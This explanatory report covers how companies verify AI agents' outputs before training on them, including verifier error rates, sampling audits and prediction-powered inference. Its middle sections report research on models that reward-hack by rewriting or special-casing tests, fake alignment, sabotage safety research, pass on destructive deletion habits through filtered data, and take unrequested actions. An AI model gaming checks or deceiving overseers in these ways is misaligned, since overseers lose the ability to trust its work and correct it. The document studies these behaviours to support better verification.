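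Even so, about a third of the attempts the verifier accepted in the outside sample had failed. Only about 17% of all attempts in that sample succeeded, compared with 58% in-house, so wrongly accepted failures made up a larger share of the accepted attempts. The 1% figure is also uncertain, since the in-house sample contained only about 60 failures. Giving the older verifiers the same underlying model, GPT-5.2, made them stricter. WebVoyager's judge then accepted only 10% of the in-house failures but rejected 44% of the successes.

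People miss failures too. After reading the Universal Verifier's reasons, the outside annotators changed 34 of their verdicts on results, 31 of them from success to failure. One annotator wrote that an agent had found the right list of maps but never gave it to the user. Rosset and colleagues also re-examined 30 attempts that human annotators for an earlier benchmark, AgentRewardBench, had labelled successful. Their expert counted eight as failures, which implies a purity of 73%. Because the sample is small, the share of failures could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 44%, and some of the disagreements may come from different standards.

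Wei and colleagues ran a similar audit of *ANCHOR*'s data. Annotators examined 100 trajectories that a model had accepted, without seeing its verdicts, and agreed that 87 were successful (95% interval 79.0% to 92.2%). This also estimates purity. It doesn't show what share of failed attempts the verifier accepted, so it can't predict the purity of data from a weaker agent or harder tasks.

Some verifiers give a score after every step instead of one verdict at the end, which lets a company stop a failing attempt early but also adds chances to stop a good one by mistake. If each check has an independent 5% chance of stopping a good attempt, 64% of good 20-step attempts will be stopped before they finish. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) sets the cutoff for stopping from attempts with known outcomes, using the most alarming value that each successful attempt reached at any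 step. The method needs at least 59 successful examples to be 95% confident of stopping at most 5% of good attempts. The same approach can limit missed failures if the examples are failed attempts. Both guarantees assume that new attempts resemble the examples, which may no longer hold as training changes the agent.

### What tests leave out

Running an agent's work gives a verifier facts that reading it may not. In *Large-Scale Terminal Agentic Trajectory Generation from Dockerized Environments*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) selected successful trajectories on command-line tasks either by running test code or by asking GPT-5.1 to judge them without running anything. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 or 8,000 trajectories from each group. The trajectories selected by tests produced the better agent at all four sizes.

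The groups were the same size, so the amount of data can't explain this. But the tests may have selected different kinds of task, and nobody measured how many trajectories in either group were correct. The result also doesn't show that filtering beats using all the data. Terminal-Universe compared those two approaches and found little or no difference.

A language model wrote both the tasks and the tests. The project produced about 1.03 million tasks but only 50,733 accepted trajectories. If the agent tried every task at least once, it failed at least 980,000 times. If the tests had wrongly passed 1% of those failures, they would have let in 9,800 bad trajectories, almost a fifth of the final set.

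A test suite can miss a mistake because it tries only some of the possible inputs. If a fault affects 1% of inputs, 20 randomly chosen tests have an 82% chance of missing it, and reducing that chance to 5% takes about 300 tests. Faults in rarer cases are harder to find, and the person or model that writes the tests may not think of those cases. For example, a program that treats every fourth year as a leap year is correct for every year from 1901 to 2099, so it will pass any number of tests that use only those years. If the model that wrote the program also writes the tests, it may include 2100 but wrongly list it as a leap year.

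Tests can also miss actions that the user didn't request. Rosset and colleagues describe a case in which a user asked an agent to compare two shops' delivery options for a car part, and the agent also added the part to a shopping cart. A test that checked only the comparison would have missed this. Their verifier checks the trajectory for unrequested actions in a separate pass, because nobody can list all of them in advance.

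### How a model learns to exploit the gaps

Training reinforces attempts that pass because of a gap in the verifier, and it does so fastest on difficult tasks. Suppose the shop's agent can either try to fix a bug or write code that recognises the dates in the tests and returns the expected answers. The special-case code always passes. Let *q* be the share of attempts that use it and *p* the pass rate of genuine attempts. In a simple model of reinforcement learning, *q* grows at a rate proportional to

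*q*(1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)

The last factor is 0.1 on routine bugs, where genuine attempts pass 90% of the time, and 0.95 on difficult bugs, where they pass 5% of the time, so the shortcut spreads 9.5 times faster on difficult bugs. As it spreads, the agent makes fewer genuine attempts and has fewer chances to learn how to fix the bug.

If *q* is zero, the agent never tries the shortcut, so training can't reinforce it. Long tasks make it more likely that the agent will find a shortcut. A model answering a maths question can change only its answer, whereas a coding agent may also be able to edit the tests, search the project for stored answers or change the computer's clock.

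An agent's steps can reveal cheating even when the result looks right. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested GPT-5 before its release. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of the model's reasoning detected many cases of cheating.

But checking steps also leaves gaps. If the reward in *DataTrace* depended only on evidence recall, an agent could earn it by opening every file. Kwok and colleagues therefore also measure precision, the share of inspected objects that lie on the path. An agent that opens 60 objects to cover a path of three has perfect recall but 5% precision.

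On web tasks, too, verifiers tend to miss more of a stronger generator's mistakes. Rosset and colleagues compared the verifiers supplied with three web benchmarks against their own verifier, which they used as the reference. When they replaced Fara-7B with GPT-5 as the agent, the share of failed attempts that the benchmark's verifier passed rose from 60% to 72% on one benchmark, from 23% to 49% on another, and from 25% to 49% on the third. This may be because a stronger agent avoids obvious failures, so its remaining failures look more like successes. The reference verifier also makes mistakes, which may account for part of the increase.

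### Work with no quick test

Suppose the shop asks an agent to research which courier it should use. A program can check whether the report's links work and its prices match the couriers' websites, but not whether the agent considered the right couriers or gave too much weight to price. If the shop follows the advice, it may not know for months whether deliveries have improved, and a change in the weather or the number of orders could also explain the result.

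Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes MIT Technology Review's reporting, says that reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where programs can easily check answers, and warns that progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

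METR's November 2026 update included tasks of both kinds. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, models are still weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

In one of the open-ended tasks, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America reports. This second result matters for training data because a company that trains on essays or research reports would need its model judge to score arguments in much the same way. Neither task shows how well models judge other kinds of research.

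Having people check work on long tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks, to provide a human comparison, would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. Reviewing finished work should take less time than doing it, but even at four hours per report, reviewing 10,000 reports would take an expert 40,000 hours, or about 20 years of full-time work.

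## Can unchecked outputs change a model's behaviour beyond the task?

In several experiments, models trained on bad code or bad health advice went on to give malicious answers about unrelated subjects. Some habits have also passed between models through data that contained no wrong answers. It is less clear whether a working agent's ordinary mistakes have such effects, because most of these experiments used deliberately flawed data.

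### From bad code to bad conduct

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning about the flaw. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers use the term *emergent misalignment* when training on one narrow kind of bad output leads to bad behaviour elsewhere.

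In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the experiment with wrong advice on eight subjects. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. One model, trained only on bad advice about car maintenance, suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Training on correct advice about the same subjects had no such effect.

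Their explanation is that models learn from ordinary text to write as many different characters, including bad ones. In GPT-4o they found a pattern of activity that is strongest in quotations from morally questionable characters, and they named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the normal model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar patterns in four open models and linked them to stories about villains in web text. Strengthening such a character makes the bad advice that training rewards more probable, but it also brings out the character's other behaviour.

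A simplified calculation shows why the type of mistake could matter. Suppose a model can write either as a careful assistant, who gets 5% of answers wrong, or as a bad adviser, who gets 50% wrong. Each wrong answer in the training data favours the bad adviser by a factor of 10, and each right answer favours the careful assistant by a factor of 1.9. The two balance when about 22% of the answers are wrong. If the wrong answers are instead a kind that a careful assistant would give only once in 2,000 answers, such as telling people never to see a doctor, the balance point falls to about 9%. Ordinary slips are weaker evidence of a bad character because careful assistants make them too.

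### How much bad data it took

Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect examples in different proportions, keeping the total at 6,000. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chat. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 with plain questions and with questions that also asked for the answer to be formatted as Python code, which made those prompts resemble the insecure examples.

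| Bad data | Mixed with | Prompts | Share of bad data at which misalignment appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtly wrong health advice | Correct health advice | Plain | 25% |
| Insecure code | Secure code | Plain | 75% |
| Insecure code | Helpful chat | Plain | Almost none, even at 90% |
| Insecure code | Helpful chat | Formatted like code | 5% |

With 20% insecure code and the code-like format, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 31.2%. In another test, 20% of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was safe recipes without fish. GPT-4o trained on this data gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip, but gave none to someone bored on a road trip.

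Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) report in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* that GPT-4o's behaviour changed noticeably only when more than 75% of the training data was incorrect, and that they saw no such effect for code. The paper's abstract, results and conclusion are inconsistent about how much bad data does harm, so the study adds little evidence on this question.

The choice of test prompts also affects whether a repair seems to work. Wang and colleagues found that training a misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code was enough to make it behave well again on their questions. After Dubiński and colleagues trained misaligned models on up to 10,000 harmless chat examples, the models did well on plain questions but still misbehaved when the prompt resembled code. If the online shop tested its coding agent only in chat, it could miss misconduct that appears when the agent edits files.

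### Planted errors and ordinary ones

The bad examples in these experiments differ in important ways from an agent's mistakes. Researchers usually told another model to write wrong examples, so all of them are harmful in a similar way. The shop's agent is trying to get the February dates right, and its mistakes are scattered among many successes.

The apparent purpose of an output can matter as much as the output itself. Betley and colleagues also trained models on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching, and found no emergent misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues later found some emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1 after such training, but only when the test prompts resembled those requests. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on data written by people, a more realistic source, and saw broad misalignment only in models that had become slightly incoherent or were slightly misaligned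 to begin with.

Small effects, such as a misalignment rate of around 5%, may also arise simply because the training data were unusual. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, fine-tuned a Llama model on harmless statements of unpopular artistic taste, and a judge model rated 5.9% of its coherent answers as misaligned. When they rescored one set of answers with different judges and cutoffs, the rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also point out that many studies of emergent misalignment use only about 50 test questions, and some use fewer than ten.

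### Rare cheating that passed the tests

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied bad examples that nobody had planted. They gave models a number puzzle with one file for the solution and one for the test, and let the models edit both. OpenAI's o4-mini produced about 16,000 attempts, and the researchers kept the 15,599 that passed the test. In about 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, the model had cheated, for example by rewriting the test so that it always passed.

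The team fine-tuned other models on this set and then used reinforcement learning that rewarded passing the test. Of eight models, only two had learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. When the other six were fine-tuned on the filtered attempts first, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B cheated in 80% to 90% of attempts at their peak. Some smaller models cheated less than 20% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever did.

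The filtered set was 98.8% pure, which would be excellent for teaching models to solve the puzzle, but its few cheating examples exposed the models to a shortcut that reinforcement learning could then make common. The models also seem to have learned a particular method of cheating from the examples. Qwen2.5-7B cheated almost entirely by rewriting the test, while a smaller model that had found its own way to cheat changed the puzzle's target number.

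### Traits that pass through correct data

A stricter test would have caught those cheats. It wouldn't help with *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, explain the basic experiment:

1. A prompt tells a teacher model that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers.
3. A filter removes any output that contains something other than numbers and separators.
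4. A student model learns to imitate the remaining lists, without seeing the prompt about cats.
5. When researchers ask the student for its favourite animal, it often says cats.

Cloud and colleagues' mathematical account, which Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) summarise in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, assumes that teacher and student start from the same parameters. In the simplest case, training has moved the teacher's parameters by a small amount Δ. Let *J* be the matrix that gives the change in a model's output on some input for a small change in each parameter. The two models' outputs then differ by about *J*Δ. If the student learns by reducing the squared difference, its first step is proportional to *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

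Δᵀ*J*ᵀ*J*Δ = |*J*Δ|²

which can't be negative. Copying the teacher on any input, even a list of numbers, therefore moves the student in the teacher's direction, or at least not in the opposite one. If the models start from different parameters, their outputs also differ for other reasons, and the guarantee no longer holds.

Tang and colleagues used small models with public training histories to test how much a shared origin between teacher and student matters. They counted transfer as clear when a student favoured the teacher's preferred animal more than every comparison student did.

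| Teacher and student | Runs with clear transfer | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared origin is therefore not necessary, but transfer is much weaker without it. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar gap in larger models. After training on the same million lists of numbers from a Qwen model with a preference for cats, a Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, while a Llama student did so in a few percent. Other studies found that preferences can pass between model families more readily through ordinary text than through numbers.

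In self-training, the model that generates the outputs and the student trained on them always share an origin. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) tracked traits across successive generations of models and found that traits that reached the first student faded slowly but did not disappear.

Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. In their tests it appeared only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on to the model, and disappeared when training updated all the parameters. It also depended on the wording around the question. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same opening instructions as training, but in only 12.9% without those instructions, close to the original model's 8.9%. However, Tang and colleagues found transfer when they updated all the parameters of a small model, so LoRA can't be the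 whole explanation.

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested whether a dangerous habit can pass from one agent to another. They trained a teacher to delete files and accounts, then had it write 400 trajectories for safe tasks such as listing folders. They discarded every trajectory that contained a word like "delete" or "remove" or named a destructive tool. Students trained on the rest chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of ambiguous tasks, compared with 1.2% for the original model. When the agents could carry out their actions, 33.9% of the students' attempts permanently destroyed something, compared with 6.4% for the original model.

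Results for the main student varied widely between training runs, from 8.8% to 59.8%. Part of the increase in first choices came from the training format rather than the teacher's habit, though that part vanished once agents could investigate before acting. The filter may also have left a clue, because it removed 39% to 84% of the biased teacher's trajectories but less than 1% of the comparison teachers'. A reviewer reading the remaining trajectories one at a time would not see what had been removed.

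### Right answers reached for the wrong reasons

A model can also learn a habit from the reasoning in a trajectory even when the final answer doesn't show that habit. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), GPT-4o-mini solved programming problems that each came with one incorrect test. The prompt instructed the model to pass the tests even if that meant fitting its code to the incorrect one. The researchers kept only solutions that didn't do this, checked many of them by hand, and removed the prompt before fine-tuning the model on them.

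The model then cheated more on new problems of the same type than it had before training. When the researchers left the prompt in the training data, cheating fell. They attribute much of the difference to the written reasoning, half of which mentioned the tests and about a third of which stated an intention to pass them. Trained without the prompt, the model learned to think about the tests even when not told to.

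GPT-4.1, which already cheated often, cheated less after training on the same data, though still more than it did with the prompt left in. Some effect appeared in every model, so subliminal learning between related models is unlikely to be the full explanation. But the training set had only 146 examples, and the researchers did not train a model on the answers alone, so the role of the reasoning is unproven. They also think this effect is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today.

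The shop could create similar data by accident. If its developer tells the agent "just get the tests to pass", and the system stores the trajectory without that instruction, a later model trained on it will learn to focus on passing tests by default.

### From cheating on tests to wider misconduct

Models that are rewarded for reward hacking may also learn to misbehave in other ways. In November 2025, Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of models trained in some of the same coding environments it uses for its products. The researchers told the models about certain loopholes, either in the prompt or through invented documents added to their training, and then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for exploiting them. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that the resulting models also cooperated with malicious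 users, sabotaged safety research and faked agreement with their training goals.

Three measures reduced the misconduct: preventing the cheating, safety training on varied situations, and *inoculation prompting*. Inoculation prompting means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable. The model still cheats, but because it has permission, cheating is no longer a sign of bad character.

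Researchers have since tried to reproduce these results on open models, and the findings differ. Jose and Stastny trained Llama-3.3-70B on programming problems with incorrect tests. When the model learned to cheat, it became more misaligned, and inoculation prompting reduced the misalignment to about the level of models that never cheated. The researchers also tried first training the model on 56,000 documents that presented cheating as acceptable. This made it describe cheating more favourably, as intended, but after reinforcement learning it was more misaligned than models not trained on the documents.

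In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tested four open models at the UK AI Security Institute. The models learned to cheat in most runs but became broadly misaligned in few. The worst results came mainly from one test, in which the model can frame a colleague for breaking the law. One small model did this in 65% of attempts, while its average across all the tests was 12.8%. Jose and Stastny note that the team found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting.

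In *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* (2026), Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on a wider range of coding tasks. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and both models cheated on some new kinds of task. Yet their scores on Anthropic's misalignment tests stayed near zero, apart from one test that Kimi had sometimes failed before training. Both models did become misaligned when the researchers fine-tuned them on bad examples.

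Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that their models learned a set of tricks instead of a general character. They had not told the models about any loopholes in advance, which may also explain the difference from Anthropic's result. Longer or better-tuned training might have had a different effect, particularly on Kimi, which they found hard to train.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a result between these two. A model trained to cheat on real coding tasks scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, but it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. The best-supported risk for a company training on its agents' logs is therefore more cheating and deception in similar work. Broad malice has appeared in some models and training setups but not in others. None of these experiments used the strongest models of late 2026.

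### What this asks of verification

A company can't detect these effects by checking only whether each answer is right. It also needs to know which model produced the data, because a trait passes most easily between closely related models. The records should include the instructions that model received, since removing them can change what a model learns from the same trajectory. Recording how much the filter rejected would also help, because if most of a generator's trajectories fail a safety filter, the ones that pass may still carry the habit that made the others fail.

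Reading the model's reasoning would reveal some problems, such as a plan to fit the code to a faulty test, but not all of them. In some of Golechha and colleagues' runs, the model worked through an honest solution in its reasoning, then cheated without mentioning it. The number lists used in subliminal learning contained no reasoning.

The company therefore also has to test how the trained model behaves in situations that resemble the training data. For the shop's agent, that means real project files, failing tests and chances to delete something. Measuring activity inside the model may give an earlier warning. In Wang and colleagues' mixtures, the toxic persona was already more active when 5% of the data was bad, even though the model gave no misaligned answers to their questions. Comparing the model with a second one, trained in the same way on harmless data of the same format, would show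 how much of any change came from the training itself.

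## How far can checking a small sample go?

Suppose the online shop's agents have produced a million fixes, and a developer needs twenty minutes to check one properly. Checking them all would take about 167 years of full-time work, while checking 299 would take two and a half weeks. A random sample of 299 can give a likely upper limit on how many of the million fixes are wrong, but it can't show which ones.

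### What 299 correct outputs show

If a share *e* of the fixes is wrong and a developer picks *n* of them at random, the chance that all *n* are right is

(1 − *e*)^*n*

If the error rate is 1%, the chance that all 299 sampled fixes are right is 0.99²⁹⁹, or 4.95%. With 298 fixes it is just over 5%. A higher error rate makes an error-free sample less likely. So if all 299 fixes are right, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. The 95% describes the method, since a batch with an error rate of 1% or more passes such an audit less than 5% of the time. The probability that this batch is good also depends on how good such batches usually are.

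For other small error rates, the sample needs to be about 3/*e*.

| Error rate to rule out | Correct outputs needed, with no errors | Errors that a million outputs could still contain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | up to 100,000 |
| 1% | 299 | up to 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | up to 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | up to 100 |

The rule allows no errors. If the developer finds one wrong fix among the 299, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%. Many good batches will fail too, since a batch with an error rate of 0.5% passes only 22% of the time. The developer can't keep drawing new samples until one has no errors, because even a batch with an error rate of 1% has about an even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts.

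These figures assume that the developer recognises every wrong fix. If the developer misses three in ten, finding no errors in the sample rules out only error rates above about 1.4%.

The remaining errors may also be concentrated in one kind of fix. If 5,000 of the million fixes concern leap years and all of them are wrong, the error rate is only 0.5%, so the batch has the same 22% chance of passing.

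### Choosing what to check

The formula works only if every fix has the same chance of selection. Developers may prefer to audit short fixes because they are quick to check. Suppose 80% of the fixes are short and 0.1% of those are wrong, while 10% of the long ones are wrong. The overall error rate is about 2.1%, but an audit of 299 short fixes would find no errors 74% of the time. An audit of 299 fixes drawn at random from the whole batch would find no errors only 0.2% of the time. Picking three days at random and checking a hundred fixes from each is also unreliable, because fixes from the same day may share a cause of failure.

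Users' checks are not a random sample either. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 scientists using ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request required greater expertise. A company that estimated its model's error rate from these follow-ups would give too much weight to difficult requests.

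Rare but costly errors need a sample of their own. Suppose 1% of the fixes change the shop's refund program, where one mistake could cost thousands of dollars, and a fifth of those fixes are wrong. These errors add 0.2 percentage points to the overall error rate, and a random sample of 299 fixes will contain about three refund fixes. If all the other fixes are right, the shop has a 55% chance of finding no errors in that sample. A separate sample of 299 from the 10,000 refund fixes would almost certainly include some of the wrong ones. To estimate the overall error rate, the shop would then weight each group's error rate by the group's share of the batch.

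Random checks are impractical for catching the rarest disasters. If one trajectory in 100,000 deletes customer records, the shop would need about 300,000 checks for a 95% chance of seeing a case. It can instead have a program search every trajectory for deletion commands and send the matches to a person. The search finds only dangers someone thought to look for, so the shop should still sample the rest.

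### When an audit expires

An audit of a sample is evidence about the batch the sample came from. It is also evidence about later outputs if the same generator keeps working on the same mix of tasks, but a new model, tool or kind of bug report can change the error rate.

Self-training changes the generator in every round, so every round needs a new audit. If the shop wants 95% confidence in the results of ten rounds together, it needs 99.5% confidence in each. That takes 528 correct outputs per round instead of 299.

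### Correcting a cheap judge

The shop could also have a language model judge all million fixes. The judge will make mistakes, but an audit can measure them, and the shop can then correct for them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general method for this. For the share of outputs that are right, it is

estimate = judge's pass rate on the unchecked outputs − (judge's pass rate on the audited outputs − share of audited outputs that are right)

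They call the part in brackets the *rectifier*, because it measures how far the judge's errors distort the result.

Suppose the judge passes 90% of the unchecked fixes. A developer audits 400 other fixes, chosen at random, and finds that 312 (78%) are right. The judge passed 360 of those 400 (90%), made up of all 312 right fixes and 48 wrong ones. Its pass rate on the audited fixes is therefore 12 percentage points too high. Subtracting those 12 points from its 90% pass rate on the unchecked fixes gives an estimate that 78% of them are right.

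The audit alone also gives 78%, but the judge makes the estimate more precise. With *n* audited outputs and *N* unchecked ones, the 95% margin is

1.96 × √(variance of the judge's errors / *n* + variance of the judge's verdicts / *N*)

The second term is negligible when *N* is very large. The judge is wrong on 12% of the audited fixes, always in the same direction, so the margin is 1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88 / 400), or 3.2 percentage points. Using the audit alone, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.78 × 0.22 / 400), or 4.1 points. Without the judge, the developer would have to check about 650 fixes to get the margin down to 3.2 points.

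The gain comes from adjusting for luck in the sample. If the developer had happened to pick slightly easier fixes, the judge might have passed 92% of them, and 80% might have been right. Since the judge passes only 90% of the unchecked fixes, the method lowers the estimate from 80% to 78%, which is 90% − (92% − 80%).

This judge improves the estimate but is a poor filter, because it accepts 55% of wrong fixes. About 13% of the fixes it accepts are wrong, and the correction doesn't show which ones.

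A worse judge can make the estimate less precise. If the judge decided by coin flip, the margin would grow to 6.4 points. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by using the data to choose how much weight to give the judge, and its results are essentially never worse than those of the audit alone.

The judge must not have learned from the audited outputs. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) notes that the method is valid even with poor predictions, but only if they are independent of the checked data. A judge trained on the 400 audited fixes would make fewer mistakes on them than on the rest, so the correction would be too small. When the checked data must also train the judge, Zrnic and Candès (*Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, 2023) train several judges, each with a different part of that data left out, and measure each judge's errors on the part it was not trained on.

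Researchers now use these corrections with language-model judges. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance when both the judge's verdicts and the correct verdicts are pass or fail, as in the shop's case. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts the method to search rankings, where people judge individual documents but each score covers a whole query.

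### Using the correction in training

Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Doubly Robust Self-Training*, apply the same idea to training. A teacher model answers *m* unchecked tasks and *n* checked ones, and a student learns from the results. Let *f*(*x*) be the teacher's answer to task *x*, *y* the correct answer, and ℓ(*x*, *y*) the student's loss on that answer, which is low when the student finds the answer probable. The student minimises

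1/(*m* + *n*) × Σ ℓ(*x*, *f*(*x*)) over all tasks

− 1/*n* × Σ ℓ(*x*, *f*(*x*)) over the checked tasks

\+ 1/*n* × Σ ℓ(*x*, *y*) over the checked tasks

The first term trains the student to imitate the teacher on every task. The second subtracts the average loss on the teacher's answers to the checked tasks, and the third adds the average loss on the correct answers to those tasks.

If the teacher is always right, the last two terms cancel, and the student learns from *m* + *n* correct answers. If the teacher is unreliable, the first two terms still cancel on average because the checked tasks are a fair sample of all the tasks. The student then learns mainly from the *n* correct answers.

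Ordinary self-training on the same data uses 1/(*m* + *n*) in all three places, which makes the correction 250 times weaker with 400 checked tasks and 99,600 unchecked ones. For example, if the "student" only has to estimate what share of the shop's fixes is right, ordinary self-training would give almost 90%, the judge's figure. The new loss gives 78%, because in this case it is the same as prediction-powered inference.

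The guarantee has several conditions:

- The checked and unchecked tasks come from the same distribution.
- The teacher did not learn from either set.
- The loss changes smoothly at the best possible parameters, and its slopes there have limited mean and variance.

At those best parameters, the slope of the corrected loss shrinks roughly in proportion to √(*d*/*n*), or √(*d*/(*m* + *n*)) if the teacher is perfect, where *d* is the number of parameters. With ordinary self-training, the slope can stay large however much data there is, pushing the student away from the best parameters. *Context-Aware Doubly-Robust Semi-Supervised Learning* (2025), which builds on this method, notes that the corrected loss equals the true loss on average. But a language model can have billions of parameters, so with only 400 checked examples the guarantee about the slope is too weak to be useful.

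If the shop deliberately makes refund fixes a larger share of the audit than of the batch, it can use a weighted version of the method, which counts each checked example less if its type is overrepresented in the audit. The average loss is then correct if either the weights are right or the teacher's answers give the right loss on average, which is why the method is called doubly robust.

Zhu and colleagues found that minimising the loss directly could make training unstable. One likely reason is that the second term rewards the student for making the teacher's wrong answers to the checked tasks less probable, and with the usual loss for language models that reward has no limit. A large model could memorise those tasks without learning anything about others. The researchers started with the teacher's answers alone and gradually introduced the correction. In the driving experiments, they added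 it only in the last pass through the data.

The driving experiments tested how well a model located cars, pedestrians and other objects in laser scans. The scores are mean average precision, in percent.

| Share of human labels used | Human labels only | Ordinary self-training | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/24 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 8.2 |
| 1/16 | 11.2 | 11.6 | 12.3 |
| 1/4 | 25.7 | 28.4 | 27.5 |

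The correction helped when labels were scarce and hurt slightly when there were more. In classifying photographs into 100 categories, it beat ordinary self-training by 5.5 points in one comparison that used 20% of the labels. On a smaller set of 10,000 photographs, the differences were under one point, and ordinary self-training sometimes did better.

Applying this loss to agents would take more work than auditing them. An audit only requires judging whether each fix works, but the third term needs a correct answer, so someone has to write a working fix whenever a checked one is broken.

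### Who pays for checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that human checking, rather than intelligence, will limit how much value AI agents produce. In their model, the cost of checking a task is

wage × time until the truth emerges / checker's experience

A compiler reports an error in milliseconds, while a venture capital investment may take years to succeed or fail. Experienced people can judge sooner, but their pay may rise faster than their speed. If an expert works four times as fast as a colleague and earns eight times as much per hour, each of the expert's checks costs twice as much.

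How much a company will spend on checking a task depends on how much of the damage from a mistake it would have to pay for. Suppose a $10,000 audit would prevent $50,000 of harm, but only $5,000 of that harm would fall on the company. The company skips the audit, even though it would save $40,000 overall. Training data creates the same problem, because if the company publishes a faulty fix, other companies' models may learn from it, and the company would not pay for the resulting damage. Catalini and colleagues recommend legal liability and insurance requirements, which would give companies a reason to spend more on checking.

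They also expect experienced checkers to become scarcer as AI takes over the junior work through which people learn. They cite a study that found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI.

Their paper is a theoretical model and doesn't measure the cost of checking. It predicts that companies will have to ration checks and rely on samples because human checking can't grow as fast as AI output. This limit matters less for estimating an error rate, since 299 checks are enough for either a million outputs or a billion. But the work of finding and repairing individual errors grows with the number of outputs.

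Many scientists already spend a substantial share of the time AI saves them checking its outputs. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. According to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, 89% of those who save time spend more than a tenth of it checking AI outputs, and 46% spend more than a quarter. For a scientist who saves seven hours, a quarter is an hour and three quarters a week. Hall notes that the survey recruited scientists through online panels, which may have overrepresented frequent AI users.

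The work involved in checking depends on the field. In an interview with Codreanu, Gamble (2026) explains in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that checking can mean reading a proof or reviewing code, but in the life sciences it can require a laboratory experiment. Health and life scientists reported spending the largest share of their saved time on checking. Unless someone records the results of these checks, a developer who later trains on the same outputs will have to treat them as unverified.

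### What to do with data that stay unchecked

Even after an audit, most of the million fixes have no reliable individual verdict. The shop could discard them, keep them apart, give them less weight in training, or use them only to teach format and skills. The right choice depends on what the model is supposed to learn.

Discarding unchecked outputs is safest when they are the model's only source for a fact, such as whether the courier delivers on Sundays, or when an audit finds the same mistake throughout a group. It loses more when the outputs come from a stronger agent, because the model can still learn useful skills from that agent's unchecked trajectories. Discarding everything unchecked would also leave mostly tasks that are easy to check.

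Some evidence favors checked data. In *RSIBench-Data*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) had four AI agents design training data for another model on six benchmarks. The stronger runs tended to use validated examples, but they also started from more accurate ideas about the model's weaknesses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of checking.

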